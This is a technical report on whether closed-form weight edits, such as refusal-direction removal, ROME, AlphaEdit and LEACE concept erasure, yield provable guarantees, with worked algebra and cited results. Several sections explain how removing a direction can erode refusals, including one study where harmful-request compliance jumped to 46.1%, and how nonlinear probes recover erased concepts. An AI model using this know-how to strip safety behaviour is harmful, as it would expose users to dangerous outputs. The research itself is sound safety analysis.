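# Can one-shot analytic weight edits give verifiable guarantees that gradient fine-tuning cannot?

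## What is a one-shot weight edit, and what counts as a guarantee?

A one-shot weight edit changes a trained neural network by using a formula to compute a single change and adding it to the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Researchers also call this an analytic or closed-form edit, and have used such edits to correct single facts in language models and to suppress unwanted behaviours. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) uses one to make a model handle harmful requests in less-resourced languages more like it handles them in English. Gradient fine-tuning, the more usual way to change a trained model, trains it further through many small weight changes, each of which lowers a measure of error called the loss.

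Because a one-shot edit is given by a formula, a researcher can use algebra to prove some properties of the edited network before running it. Fine-tuning for several thousand steps leaves no short expression to reason about. Whether a one-shot edit can therefore give a guarantee that fine-tuning cannot depends on exactly which property is guaranteed, and for which inputs.

### The parts of a transformer

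Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), starts with a vector for each token, and updates that vector layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It is simply the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far:

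stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention part moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) part works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026). The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

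Most of the edits in this report change the second of the two weight matrices in an MLP. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats this matrix, W, as a memory. For each token, W multiplies a vector k, the key, to produce a vector v = Wk, the value, which is added to the residual stream. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention. A linear layer is a step that multiplies its input by a matrix, as this one does. Activations are the vectors a network computes for a particular input.

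A direction is a unit vector d in activation space. The projection of an activation y onto d, dᵀy, measures how much of y lies along d. Researchers commonly estimate a "refusal direction" by averaging a model's activations over harmful requests that it refuses and over harmless requests that it answers, then taking the difference between the two averages. The claim that this vector represents refusal is an empirical finding about a model, and it may be only roughly true.

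### A formula applied once, or many steps

Write the changed matrix as W′ = W + Δ. Both approaches produce some Δ, by different routes.

Fine-tuning repeats one update rule, which Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, state in its standard form:

new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient of the loss over a small batch of examples)

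Here η is the step size, and the gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Training computes each gradient at the current weights, so step 500 depends on the previous 499 steps and on the order of the examples. LoRA, a popular variant that uses fewer resources, trains only a low-rank addition to each matrix, but it finds that addition through the same kind of steps.

An analytic edit computes the weight change Δ directly from a formula. The simplest kind is a rank-one edit, Δ = urᵀ, where u is a column vector and rᵀ is a row vector. For an input x, the edit adds (rᵀx)u to the layer's output, so rᵀx measures how strongly x matches a pattern and determines how much of u is added. A directional edit, W′ = (I − ddᵀ)W, has this form and removes the part of the layer's output along d. The basic fact edit also has this form, and it makes a chosen key produce a new value while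 changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible in the least-squares sense.

One-shot edits can depend on inputs that must first be estimated. Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the matrix in a single calculation, but that calculation needs three inputs. The new value comes from a numerical optimisation that searches for a vector to replace the layer's output and make the model predict the new fact. The key is an average over 50 short random texts that the model generates, each followed by the subject of the fact. The third input summarises typical keys from a sample of Wikipedia. None of this trains the weights, so ROME still counts as an analytic edit, though its exact algebra starts from estimates. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also rely on estimates in *SWEET*. Their directional edit needs no training, but they estimate the directions from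 20 pairs of mathematics problems, with and without an irrelevant addition, and use further problems to decide how many parts of the model to edit.

Avoiding gradients does not guarantee anything either. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave frontier models sixteen examples of a simple task, such as naming antonyms, and had them rewrite the weights of a small language model without computing any gradients. The finished edits by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 88.5% accuracy, about level with four gradient-based methods at 86.5 to 88.2%. Under a question-and-answer wording that the editor had not seen, accuracy fell to 13%, while a rank-one update trained by gradients on the same sixteen examples kept 48%. The editor had fitted its changes to one prompt format, without any proof that they would work in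 others.

### The four parts of a guarantee

The standard way to state what a software proof shows is to give a condition on a computation's inputs and a condition on its result, as Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) does. A simple example is the claim that x + 1 is at most 1 for every x of at most 0.1, which is false because x = 0.1 is a counterexample. A more realistic example is a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders by choosing the action with the lowest score. If the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and the aircraft itself is fast, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines the verification problem in the same terms, where the answer is either a certificate that the output condition holds for every permitted input or a counterexample.

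That supplies two parts of a guarantee, the property and the inputs it covers. A guarantee for a weight edit also needs the proof's assumptions and a way to check the result.

The guaranteed property needs careful wording, because an edit can satisfy one property but not a closely related one. Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, deliberately damage language models and repair them by projection. In their worked example, the damage adds (3, 0) to an original weight column (1, 2), giving (4, 2). Removing the whole horizontal component leaves (0, 2), which eliminates the damage but also the 1 that belonged to the original. The repair can therefore guarantee that the fault is removed, but not that the original is restored.

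One easily overlooked and rarely stated assumption is that the model computes with real numbers, as the algebra does. Albarghouthi notes that most verification research of this kind analyses networks in real arithmetic, although they run in floating point or another machine format. Fu and colleagues run their edited models in a 16-bit format, where rounding can turn a projection that should be exactly zero into a small non-zero number. A usable guarantee therefore has to include a numerical tolerance as well as an algebraic identity.

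The check should be a calculation whose result would be different if the property failed. It also matters whether the person doing it needs only the edited weights, or also the original weights or the data behind the edit.

A guarantee can have all four parts and still be of little use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates verification (did I build the system right?) from validation (did I build the right system?). If d captures mainly the tone of refusals and little of the decision to refuse, the model may still refuse even with a correct proof that a layer no longer adds anything along d. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for much more than an identity about a matrix can provide: a mathematical specification of acceptable effects, a model of the world in which the system acts, and a verifier that connects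 the two. The paper's reason is that conclusions from testing depend on strong assumptions, notably that the inputs in use resemble those in the test.

### Four levels

What someone proves about an edited model can sit at any of four levels.

1. The weights. The property concerns the stored numbers, for example dᵀW′ = 0. Another example is that everything outside a chosen set of weights has stayed the same. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* freezes all the weights of a layer except those of the neurons it identifies with safety, and anyone with both versions of the file can confirm such a freeze by comparing them.
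2. One layer's activations. Here the property is about what the edited layer computes, such as dᵀW′x = 0 for every possible input x, or unchanged outputs for a stated set of keys.
3. Outputs on listed prompts. The edited model gives acceptable answers to these 500 questions, under fixed settings. Running it settles the matter.
4. Behaviour on every input in a region. Albarghouthi gives the example of a sentence classifier whose verdict must not change when a synonym replaces any one word. Once many words may change at the same time, the variants soon become too numerous to test one by one, and only a proof that treats them together will do.

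A proof at one level does not by itself carry over to the next. Going from the first level to the second can be easy. If dᵀW′ = 0, then dᵀW′x = 0 for every x, so the layer's output has no component along d, provided that the layer adds no constant term with such a component. Going from the second level to the third is usually harder. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) collects a matrix K₀ of protected keys and requires the change Δ to satisfy ΔK₀ = 0, a null-space constraint. This means that W′K₀ = WK₀, so the layer's outputs for those keys don't change. The abstract, however, promises that the whole model's output will stay unchanged for queries about preserved knowledge. That would require every token of the query to produce, at each edited layer, a key that is in K₀ or is a linear combination of keys in it. K₀ comes from a sample of 100,000 facts, and a user's question may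 produce keys that don't meet this condition.

Recent results show how large the gap between these levels can be in practice. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 210 kinds of task that involved building, altering or analysing small networks by working on their weights, without any training. The model passed all 448 instances in which the weights alone determine the right answer. It passed 514 of the 742 instances in which the grade depended on how a network behaves on real data withheld from the model. On a subset of 30 hard instances, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra passed 29, compared with 13 for GPT-6 Astra. However, a pass on hidden photographs only shows how the network behaves on those photographs.

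### Proving a method and checking a model

A theorem about a method guarantees that every model the method produces has some property, while a check of a finished model examines only one set of weights. You can have one without the other, and the clearest case is machine unlearning, where the goal is to make a model forget some of its training data.

Thudi and colleagues show that unlearning cannot be defined by a model's weights alone, for example by requiring that training without a person's data could have produced them. Different batches of examples can produce practically the same gradient step, so a dataset with the person's data and one without it can lead to the same weights. A model owner could then claim to have unlearned the data without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only for the algorithm, so an owner has to show which procedure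 they ran. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) likewise finds that definitions based on comparison with a retrained model cannot be audited from the released model alone, and proposes a statistical criterion on the model's outputs instead.

By contrast, anyone who has W′ and d can check that dᵀW′ = 0 by multiplying them, without knowing or trusting how the weights were produced. The result holds only for that file, and a later change to the weights can undo it. A theorem about the editing method covers every model edited that way, but it applies to a given model only if someone ran the method correctly on inputs that meet the theorem's assumptions.

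### The formula or the constraint

We can check that dᵀW′ = 0 in the same way whether W′ came from a formula or from gradient steps. Checking that ΔK₀ = 0 also doesn't depend on how Δ was computed. So the closed form may matter less than it seems, and the guarantee may come from the constraint on the change.

Two of Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's cases point that way. Both merge image classifiers without training, and both use the same shortcut. A ReLU unit passes on a positive input and turns a negative one into zero, so a unit whose input is never negative is linear, and many such units can be folded into one small matrix. The calculation was equally direct in both cases, but only in the first had anyone shown that its condition held. There, GPT-6 Astra established the condition from the weights, since the features entering the units are never negative, and neither are the weights and constants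 of most of the units. That holds for every possible photograph, and all 70 instances passed. In the second case, it assumed the condition and tested the merged network on artificial images it had made. Its passes fell from 9 of 9 to 2 of 10 as the designers trained idle parts of the networks to mislead more strongly. In one failed merge that the researchers took apart, putting the ReLUs back removed the loss of accuracy.

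The question is then whether, for each property that an analytic edit provably has, the proof depends on the formula itself or only on a condition that the final Δ satisfies. If it depends only on the condition, gradient training that ends with a Δ satisfying the same condition has the same guarantee, and the formula's advantage is that it finds such a Δ with less compute or more reliably. If the proof depends on the formula itself, it does not carry over to fine-tuning.

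## What is proved when an edit removes or shifts one direction?

A directional edit changes how much of a layer's output lies along one direction d. For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the edit is

W′ = (I − αddᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix and α sets the strength. At α = 1 the edit removes the whole component along d, at α = 0.5 it removes half, and a negative α enlarges the component. The same algebra can weaken a safeguard as well as strengthen it, because nothing in it depends on what d represents.

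### Removing a direction from one layer

Multiplying out the formula gives W′x = Wx − α(dᵀWx)d, which is the old output minus α times its part along d. Since d has length one, dᵀd = 1, and projecting both sides onto d gives

dᵀW′x = (1 − α)dᵀWx

This holds for every vector x, including vectors that no prompt produces. If z is perpendicular to d, then zᵀd = 0, so zᵀW′x = zᵀWx. For the same input, the edit therefore changes only the part of the output along d.

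At α = 1, (I − ddᵀ)W is the only matrix that has no output along d and agrees with W in every direction orthogonal to d. Gradient training that met both conditions would have to end at the same weights. In this case, the proof depends on the conditions, and the formula is just the quickest way to meet them.

The weight change is the rank-one matrix Δ = −αd(Wᵀd)ᵀ. (If Wᵀd = 0, Wx never has a component along d and the edit does nothing.) The usual measure of its size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a column times a row, this norm is the product of the two lengths. *When to Stop Reusing* (2026) proves this identity while analysing training gradients. With α positive, the edit therefore has norm α‖Wᵀd‖. The projection changes by α(Wᵀd)ᵀx, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most α‖Wᵀd‖‖x‖ in magnitude.

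Take W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], d = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (1, 1). The original output is Wx = (2, 1), and its projection onto d is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Full removal subtracts 2.0 × d = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection onto d is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The vector Wᵀd = (1.2, 0.8) has length √2.08, or about 1.44.

| α | Output W′x | Projection onto d | Component along (0.8, −0.6) | Norm of edit | Most the projection could change |
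|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (1.4, 0.2) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.44 | 2.04 |

The bound is nearly tight in this example because x points in almost the same direction as Wᵀd. Rounding the entries of the edited matrix, [[1.28, −0.48], [−0.96, 0.36]], to bfloat16, a 16-bit format, changes the zero projection in the last row to about −0.0008.

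The removal identity holds for x of any length, but the bound on the change is useful only if ‖x‖ is limited, which normalisation ensures. RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that the length of the result is at most the largest scale times √n, where n is the number of entries. For n = 4,096 and scales of at most 1, the length is at most 64 for any prompt. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) gives a similar result for LayerNorm, an older form.

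The matrices that directional edits usually change don't receive their inputs straight from a normalisation step. The attention output matrix receives a weighted average of "value" vectors, which an earlier matrix computes from normalised inputs. An average can't be longer than the longest vector in it, so, as *When to Stop Reusing* shows, the input's length is at most the normalised length times the most that the earlier matrix can stretch a vector. The limit for the MLP's output matrix likewise depends on the matrices that feed it. Both limits are finite, but each multiplies several worst cases and may be far above any length that occurs in use. In a model with no normalisation, one has to track the possible growth layer by layer from the weights, as *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) does.

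### Raising the projection

A negative α enlarges whatever projection the layer already has, so a negative projection becomes more negative. Pushing outputs towards d takes a different edit, W′ = W + βdrᵀ, where r is a vector that determines which inputs trigger the push. Then

dᵀW′x = dᵀWx + βrᵀx

The component at right angles to d again stays the same. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a rank-one edit can leave that component unchanged only if its column vector points along d, so only r and the strength β remain to be chosen. The edit has norm β‖r‖ and changes the projection onto d by at most β‖r‖‖x‖ for an input x.

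That bound limits how far the projection can move, but it doesn't guarantee a rise. The projection rises only for inputs x with rᵀx above zero, and it falls by the same amount for −x. *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that makes models refuse harmful requests more often, using the average of W's rows as r. With that choice, rᵀx is the average entry of the layer's original output, which can be positive or negative. The paper justifies the choice by what happens for an average input, which is a weaker claim than one about every input.

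Adding βd to the layer's bias (the constant vector that some layers add to their output) raises the projection by exactly β for every x, regardless of ‖x‖. Many language models have no bias in this layer, so an editor would have to add one.

### From one layer to the whole model

The residual stream is a running sum, so its projection onto d is the sum of the projections of everything the model has written into it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that whatever a layer adds stays in that sum at every later depth. Removing d from one layer's output therefore doesn't remove it from the stream.

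To keep the stream free of d, an editor has to project d out of everything that writes to it. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) lists the attention output matrices, the MLP output matrices, the embedding matrix that supplies each token's starting vector, and the positional embeddings where a model has them. The editor also has to project d out of any biases these layers add, since a constant b contributes dᵀb for every prompt. If none of these terms has a component along d, and no normalisation step between an edited matrix and the stream rescales the output, then the stream has no component along d at any layer for any prompt.

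This proof works only for complete removal. If an editor applies α = 0.5 to every writer, each layer writes half of what it would have written along d for the input it receives. But the earlier edits have already changed that input, so the final projection may be more or less than half of the original. At α = 1 this doesn't matter, because each layer writes zero along d whatever input it receives.

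SWEET, Fu and colleagues' method for making models less easily distracted by irrelevant details in mathematics problems, edits only part of the model. It scores each attention head and MLP neuron by how much it writes, on average, along an estimated direction d. It then projects d out of the output weights of every attention head with a positive score, and of the top 25% of the MLP neurons with positive scores. This guarantees that the contribution of each edited head or neuron has no component along d for any input, but the unedited ones still write along d.

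In the two-by-two example, the columns of W act as two neurons, which contribute 1.2 and 0.8 to the projection of 2.0. Editing only the first column reduces the projection to 0.8. For the input (0, 5), which activates only the second neuron, the projection stays at 4.0. SWEET's identity therefore doesn't imply that any whole layer stops writing along d. For the attention heads, the edit may even overshoot. Once the heads with positive averages contribute nothing, the remaining heads each average zero or less, so the heads' total also averages zero or less on the data used for scoring.

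SWEET also estimates a separate direction for each layer, so even an edit of every unit would leave other layers able to write along any one layer's direction. It uses different kinds of direction for heads and neurons. One kind comes from comparing whole solutions with and without the irrelevant detail, and the other comes from the points in a solution where the detail most changes the model's next-token predictions.

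The evidence that SWEET works is experimental. Across five reasoning models and five benchmarks, accuracy rose by an average of 11.8 percentage points on problems with an irrelevant condition and by 2 points on the original problems. A language-model judge, comparing solutions before and after the edit, found less use of the irrelevant condition in 52.8% of pairs and more in 3.4%. Some results got worse, and one model's accuracy on an unmodified benchmark fell from 73.5% to 71.3%. These are good results for an edit based on 20 pairs of problems, but they don't follow from the algebra, and they concern only irrelevant information in mathematics problems.

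### From no component to no behaviour

Even if an edit removes d from the entire stream, the behaviour may remain, depending on how d relates to it, and d is only an estimate. Suppose a layer encodes a concept along a true direction t, and d has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with t. Removing d still leaves a vector 31% as long as the original signal, because √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31, and a later layer could respond to that remainder.

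More data reduces some of this uncertainty. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared directions estimated from small samples with directions estimated from 500 pairs of activations. The small-sample estimates generally moved closer to the 500-pair estimates as the samples grew, but at quite different rates across 36 datasets of behaviours. Some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proves that when a model represents more concepts than its activation space has dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can produce exactly the same difference vector, so the vector alone isn't enough to identify the mixture.

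Such mixing happens in practice. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) wanted to stop a Llama 2 model from refusing harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. They estimated a direction for these false refusals and removed it. The model's rate of compliance with truly harmful requests rose from 2.3% to 46.1%, because the direction overlapped with the one for justified refusals. When they made the false-refusal direction orthogonal to the other before removing it, the projection identity held just as it had the first time, but the rate was 3.1%, and the model still answered many more of the harmless questions than it had before editing.

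A projection of zero may not mean that the concept is absent. If ordinary inputs have projections around 5 and inputs that trigger the behaviour have projections around 9, then zero lies outside both groups. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) objects that directional removal therefore doesn't guarantee a meaningful activation, and reports that one model produced nonsense after it. One repair is to remove the component and add back a constant vector cd, which sets the projection to c for every input. This is just as easy to prove, but it also requires an estimate of c.

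A behaviour may also depend on directions other than d. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, studied two small models and found that a single direction was enough to control refusals that came from safety training. Several distinct directions, estimated by different methods, worked about equally well, so none of them is uniquely the refusal direction. When the models refused ordinary questions because they had been told to refuse everything, even removing or adding five directions at once didn't reliably control the refusals. The same outward behaviour can evidently depend on different directions in different contexts.

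The same logic applies when an edit removes several directions together. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, W′ = (I − UUᵀ)W removes all of them from the layer's output. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used this edit with up to twelve directions that separate a reckless persona from a cautious one in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The edit covered six of the 96 matrices that write to the stream across the model's 48 layers. Nadaf then measured how hard the model's activations had to be pushed towards the reckless persona before the model preferred misaligned answers. The edited model needed no stronger push than the original, and when Nadaf estimated the persona signal again, about 97% of it lay inside the directions that the edit had removed. This is consistent with the algebra, because the other 90 matrices could still write there.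 In a separate test on a model that fine-tuning had already made misaligned, removing the persona directions from the activations while the model wrote its answers eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf couldn't tell whether the rest used other routes or whether the removal was too weak.

Later layers can also compensate for what an edit removes. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because the edit preserves everything orthogonal to d, including any information from which a later layer could compute the same concept. Editing every writer prevents later layers from restoring the concept along d, but they can still represent it along another direction and use it.

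Researchers have seen this general kind of compensation, which they call self-repair, since at least 2023. That year, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* that disabling one attention layer made another compensate. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of various families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, but it sometimes more than made up for the loss.

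Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simple explanation for why part of a behaviour survives an edit. In four models judging whether statements were true or false, they weakened the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict and measured how later parts of the network responded. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the amount of signal removed, and 52 of those had been opposing that signal. Removing the signal therefore also removes the opposition to it, so part of the behaviour survives without any component switching on to replace what was lost. Their experiments disabled single neurons rather than a direction across the whole stream, so they bear most directly on partial edits such as SWEET.

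## What does linear concept erasure prove, and against whom?

A directional edit removes one chosen direction, but its algebra doesn't show whether the rest of the activation still reveals the concept. Linear concept erasure instead changes a sample of labelled activations, such as those for biographies marked with the subject's gender, so that a linear classifier can no longer learn to predict the label from them. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that provably does this with the smallest possible change.

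### Linear guardedness

A linear predictor turns an activation x into scores Ax + b, where A is a matrix and b a constant vector. Activations linearly guard a concept if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of the concept achieves a lower average loss than the best constant prediction. A loss is convex if its value at the average of any two predictions is never above the average of its values at each. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is convex.

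Belrose and colleagues prove that activations linearly guard a concept exactly when every class has the same mean activation, or equivalently, when every entry of x has zero covariance with every class label. The proof that equal means are sufficient uses the convexity of the loss, which makes a predictor's average loss over a class at least the loss at its average score for that class. Because the predictor is linear, that average score is the score of the class's mean activation. If all classes share one mean, they also share this score, so predicting it for every input does at least as well. Equal means are also necessary because, when the means differ, the cross-entropy loss has a nonzero slope at the best constant predictor, so some small step away from it lowers the loss.

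A one-dimensional example shows how weak this guarantee can be. Suppose half of class A sits at −1 and half at +1, while all of class B sits at 0. Both classes have mean 0, so no linear predictor can beat a constant on a convex loss. Yet the nonlinear rule "A if |x| is above 0.5" separates the classes perfectly. If the classes are equally large, even the single threshold "A if x is above 0.5" is 75% accurate, because it is right for all of B and half of A, while a constant guess is 50% accurate. The theorem allows this because it covers only convex losses, and classification error is not convex.

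### The smallest eraser

An affine eraser has the form r(x) = Px + b. It multiplies every difference between class means by P, so it achieves linear guardedness exactly when P sends all those differences to zero. Many matrices do. LEACE picks the one that moves the activations least:

r(x) = x − S⁺QS(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation. The matrix S whitens the activations, which means that it rescales them to have equal variance in every direction and no correlations, and S⁺ undoes the whitening. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that covary with the concept. For a concept with two classes, let δ be the difference between their means and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. If Σ has an inverse, the formula reduces to

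r(x) = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The eraser and a directional edit with d = δ/‖δ‖ both subtract a multiple of δ from each activation, and they differ only in how much they subtract. The directional edit sends δ to zero, so it gives linear guardedness too, provided that δ comes from the same activations that the edit changes.

Belrose and colleagues give a small example. Class 1 consists of the points (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and class 2 of (1, 0) and (−1, −2), all equally likely. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so they differ only in the second entry. The directional edit sets that entry to zero, and the average squared change is 2. LEACE sets it equal to the first entry, which carries no information about the class but partly predicts the second entry, and the average squared change is 1.

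"Smallest" therefore means the least average squared distance on the fitting data, among affine functions of x. The same formula is optimal however one weights the directions when measuring distance, but this does not limit how much the model's behaviour will change. An eraser that also uses each input's label can make a smaller change by subtracting the difference between the mean of that input's class and the overall mean.

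LEACE can also lengthen vectors, which an orthogonal projection never does. In some models this made activations grow until the outputs were no longer valid numbers. The remedy was to mix LEACE's matrix with that of an orthogonal projection. Both matrices send δ to zero, so any mixture of them does too.

The guarantee comes from this condition on P, not from the formula. In tests on the older language model BERT, an eraser trained by gradient steps nearly hid gender from linear classifiers but took about a hundred times as long as LEACE.

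### Folding the eraser into the weights

Belrose and colleagues apply their eraser to activations while the model runs, but an editor can often build it into the weights. If a layer computes y = Wx + c and the eraser for its output is r(y) = Py + b, then

r(Wx + c) = (PW)x + (Pc + b)

A layer with weights PW and bias Pc + b therefore gives the erased output for every x. If the layer has no bias, the editor can use PW alone. The concept stays guarded, because guardedness depends only on P, but the mean activation may shift and the change is no longer the smallest.

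The editor can instead fold the eraser into the next layer. If that layer has weights V and bias c, its new weights are VP and its new bias is Vb + c. Every matrix that takes the vector as input needs this change, since an unedited matrix would still receive the original vector.

Neither method works across a nonlinear step such as normalisation. For example, if class A consists of (3, 1) and (−1, 1), and all of class B sits at (1, 1), both means are (1, 1). Scaling every vector to length one moves A's mean to about (0.12, 0.51) and B's to (0.71, 0.71), so a linear classifier can detect the concept again. An eraser folded into a matrix that writes to the residual stream acts before the next layer's normalisation, so it guarantees nothing about what that layer receives. For language models, Belrose and colleagues place the eraser just after normalisation, where an editor could fold it into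 the matrices that take the result as input.

An eraser P applied to the residual stream at one depth can't be folded into the weights, because the stream bypasses each layer through a connection that has no weight matrix. Multiplying everything that adds to the stream by P would change the inputs to the layers before that depth, and so change the class means that P was meant to equalise. An eraser that needs each input's label also can't be turned into a fixed matrix.

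### What nonlinear classifiers recover

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, tested LEACE on embeddings of face photographs (the activations a model outputs as a summary of its input). They used four image models and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, treating one of each pair as the secret. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that an attacker's classifier scores a random image with the secret attribute above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A linear classifier trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser scored exactly 0.5 every time, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear attackers averaged 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the model, but small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90, almost as high as before erasure.

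*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports similar weaknesses in text models. It tests five earlier erasers, though not LEACE, on three datasets. On activations from a fine-tuned BERT, nonlinear classifiers still scored 12 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best of the five had been applied. Some of the five were nonlinear, so using a nonlinear eraser doesn't solve the problem by itself.

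Their work also shows why a failed attack is weak evidence of erasure. After one trial eraser, neural networks did no better than chance, while a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, reached about 80% accuracy. The neural networks did about as well once the same activations were compressed into fewer dimensions, so the information had survived the eraser in a form that made training difficult.

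### Keeping the task, and leaking within it

Erasing gender can damage a model's ability to predict professions, because the two are correlated. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) therefore adds a second condition, that P must leave the covariance between the activations and a task label unchanged. Its method, SPLINCE, makes the smallest change that meets both conditions. SPLINCE requires that the task and the concept share no direction after whitening.

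Near that limit, the extra condition makes the projection lengthen some vectors considerably. If the two whitened directions are 10° apart, some vectors become 1/sin 10°, or about 5.8, times as long in the whitened coordinates, where LEACE never lengthens any. SPLINCE also doesn't help if someone retrains a linear classifier on the erased activations without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), because Holstege and colleagues prove that all projections which remove the same subspace then lead to the same predictions. It can help when the later weights stay fixed, as they normally do after a weight edit.

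Neither method guarantees anything about how a classifier treats women and men within one profession. Belrose and colleagues measured how much more often a classifier recognised the correct profession for one gender than for the other. Erasing gender from BERT's activations cut this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the edited activations. Linear guardedness only equalises the average activation for all women and all men, so a classifier can still treat female and male surgeons differently.

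He and colleagues prove that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable when the task and the concept are associated. Their main case uses 19,237 chest X-rays, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, against 11% of the others. If a linear score averaged 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 otherwise, and were unrelated to the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, it would average 0.88 with a tube and 0.11 without. Guardedness requires those two averages to be equal, so the score has to differ by tube status within at least one diagnosis. SPLINCE can't avoid this because it is designed to preserve the linear task signal.

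The researchers then developed a variant, TC-LEACE, which uses the same kind of formula to equalise the means within each diagnosis but does not guarantee guardedness over the whole population. The table shows the attackers' AUROC on new patients, for embeddings from a model trained on chest X-rays. The attackers know each patient's diagnosis, and their scores compare only patients with the same diagnosis.

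| Embeddings | Collapsed lung, linear classifier | Tube, linear attacker | Tube, better of linear and neural attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.907 | 0.822 | 0.870 |
| LEACE | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.771 |
| TC-LEACE | 0.865 | 0.624 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE leaks about as much as LEACE and damages the diagnosis far less. But its benefit depends on a strong association. Across the 85 pairs of face attributes, most of them weakly associated, the improvement did not pass the preset statistical test.

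An edit that used each image's label to subtract the average difference between the groups raised the neural attacker's score within diagnoses from 0.877 on the original embeddings to 0.944. Part of that difference comes from the diagnosis, so among patients with the same diagnosis, the edit subtracts too much and creates a new difference between those with tubes and those without.

### New data

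Even the linear guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to fit the eraser. The sample class means differ slightly from the true ones, so erasing the difference between the sample means leaves some difference between the true means. If the original difference was large compared with the sampling error, He et al. estimate that the squared length of the remaining difference, after whitening, is about (m − 1)/(n p(1 − p)), where m is the number of dimensions, n the number of examples and p the share in one class. Under this estimate, the remaining difference grows with the number of dimensions but not with the strength of the original signal.

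For activations with 4,096 entries and 10,000 examples split evenly between two Gaussian classes, an attacker who knew the remaining direction would reach an AUROC of about 0.82. With a million examples, the AUROC would fall to about 0.54. Real attackers must estimate the direction from their own data and will do worse. Rare concepts are the main difficulty, because a small p has the same effect as a small sample. In the X-ray data, TC-LEACE had to estimate one of its two directions from only about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung.

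To separate sampling error from the unavoidable leak, He and colleagues also fitted the erasers to the same embeddings the attackers would target. Linear attackers then scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. Sampling error therefore does not fully explain the leak that remained within diagnoses after LEACE.

### Guarantees against any classifier

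Stopping every classifier requires the erased activations to be statistically independent of the concept, a much stronger condition than equal means. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that this is generally infeasible without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, activations could hold the concept in encrypted form.

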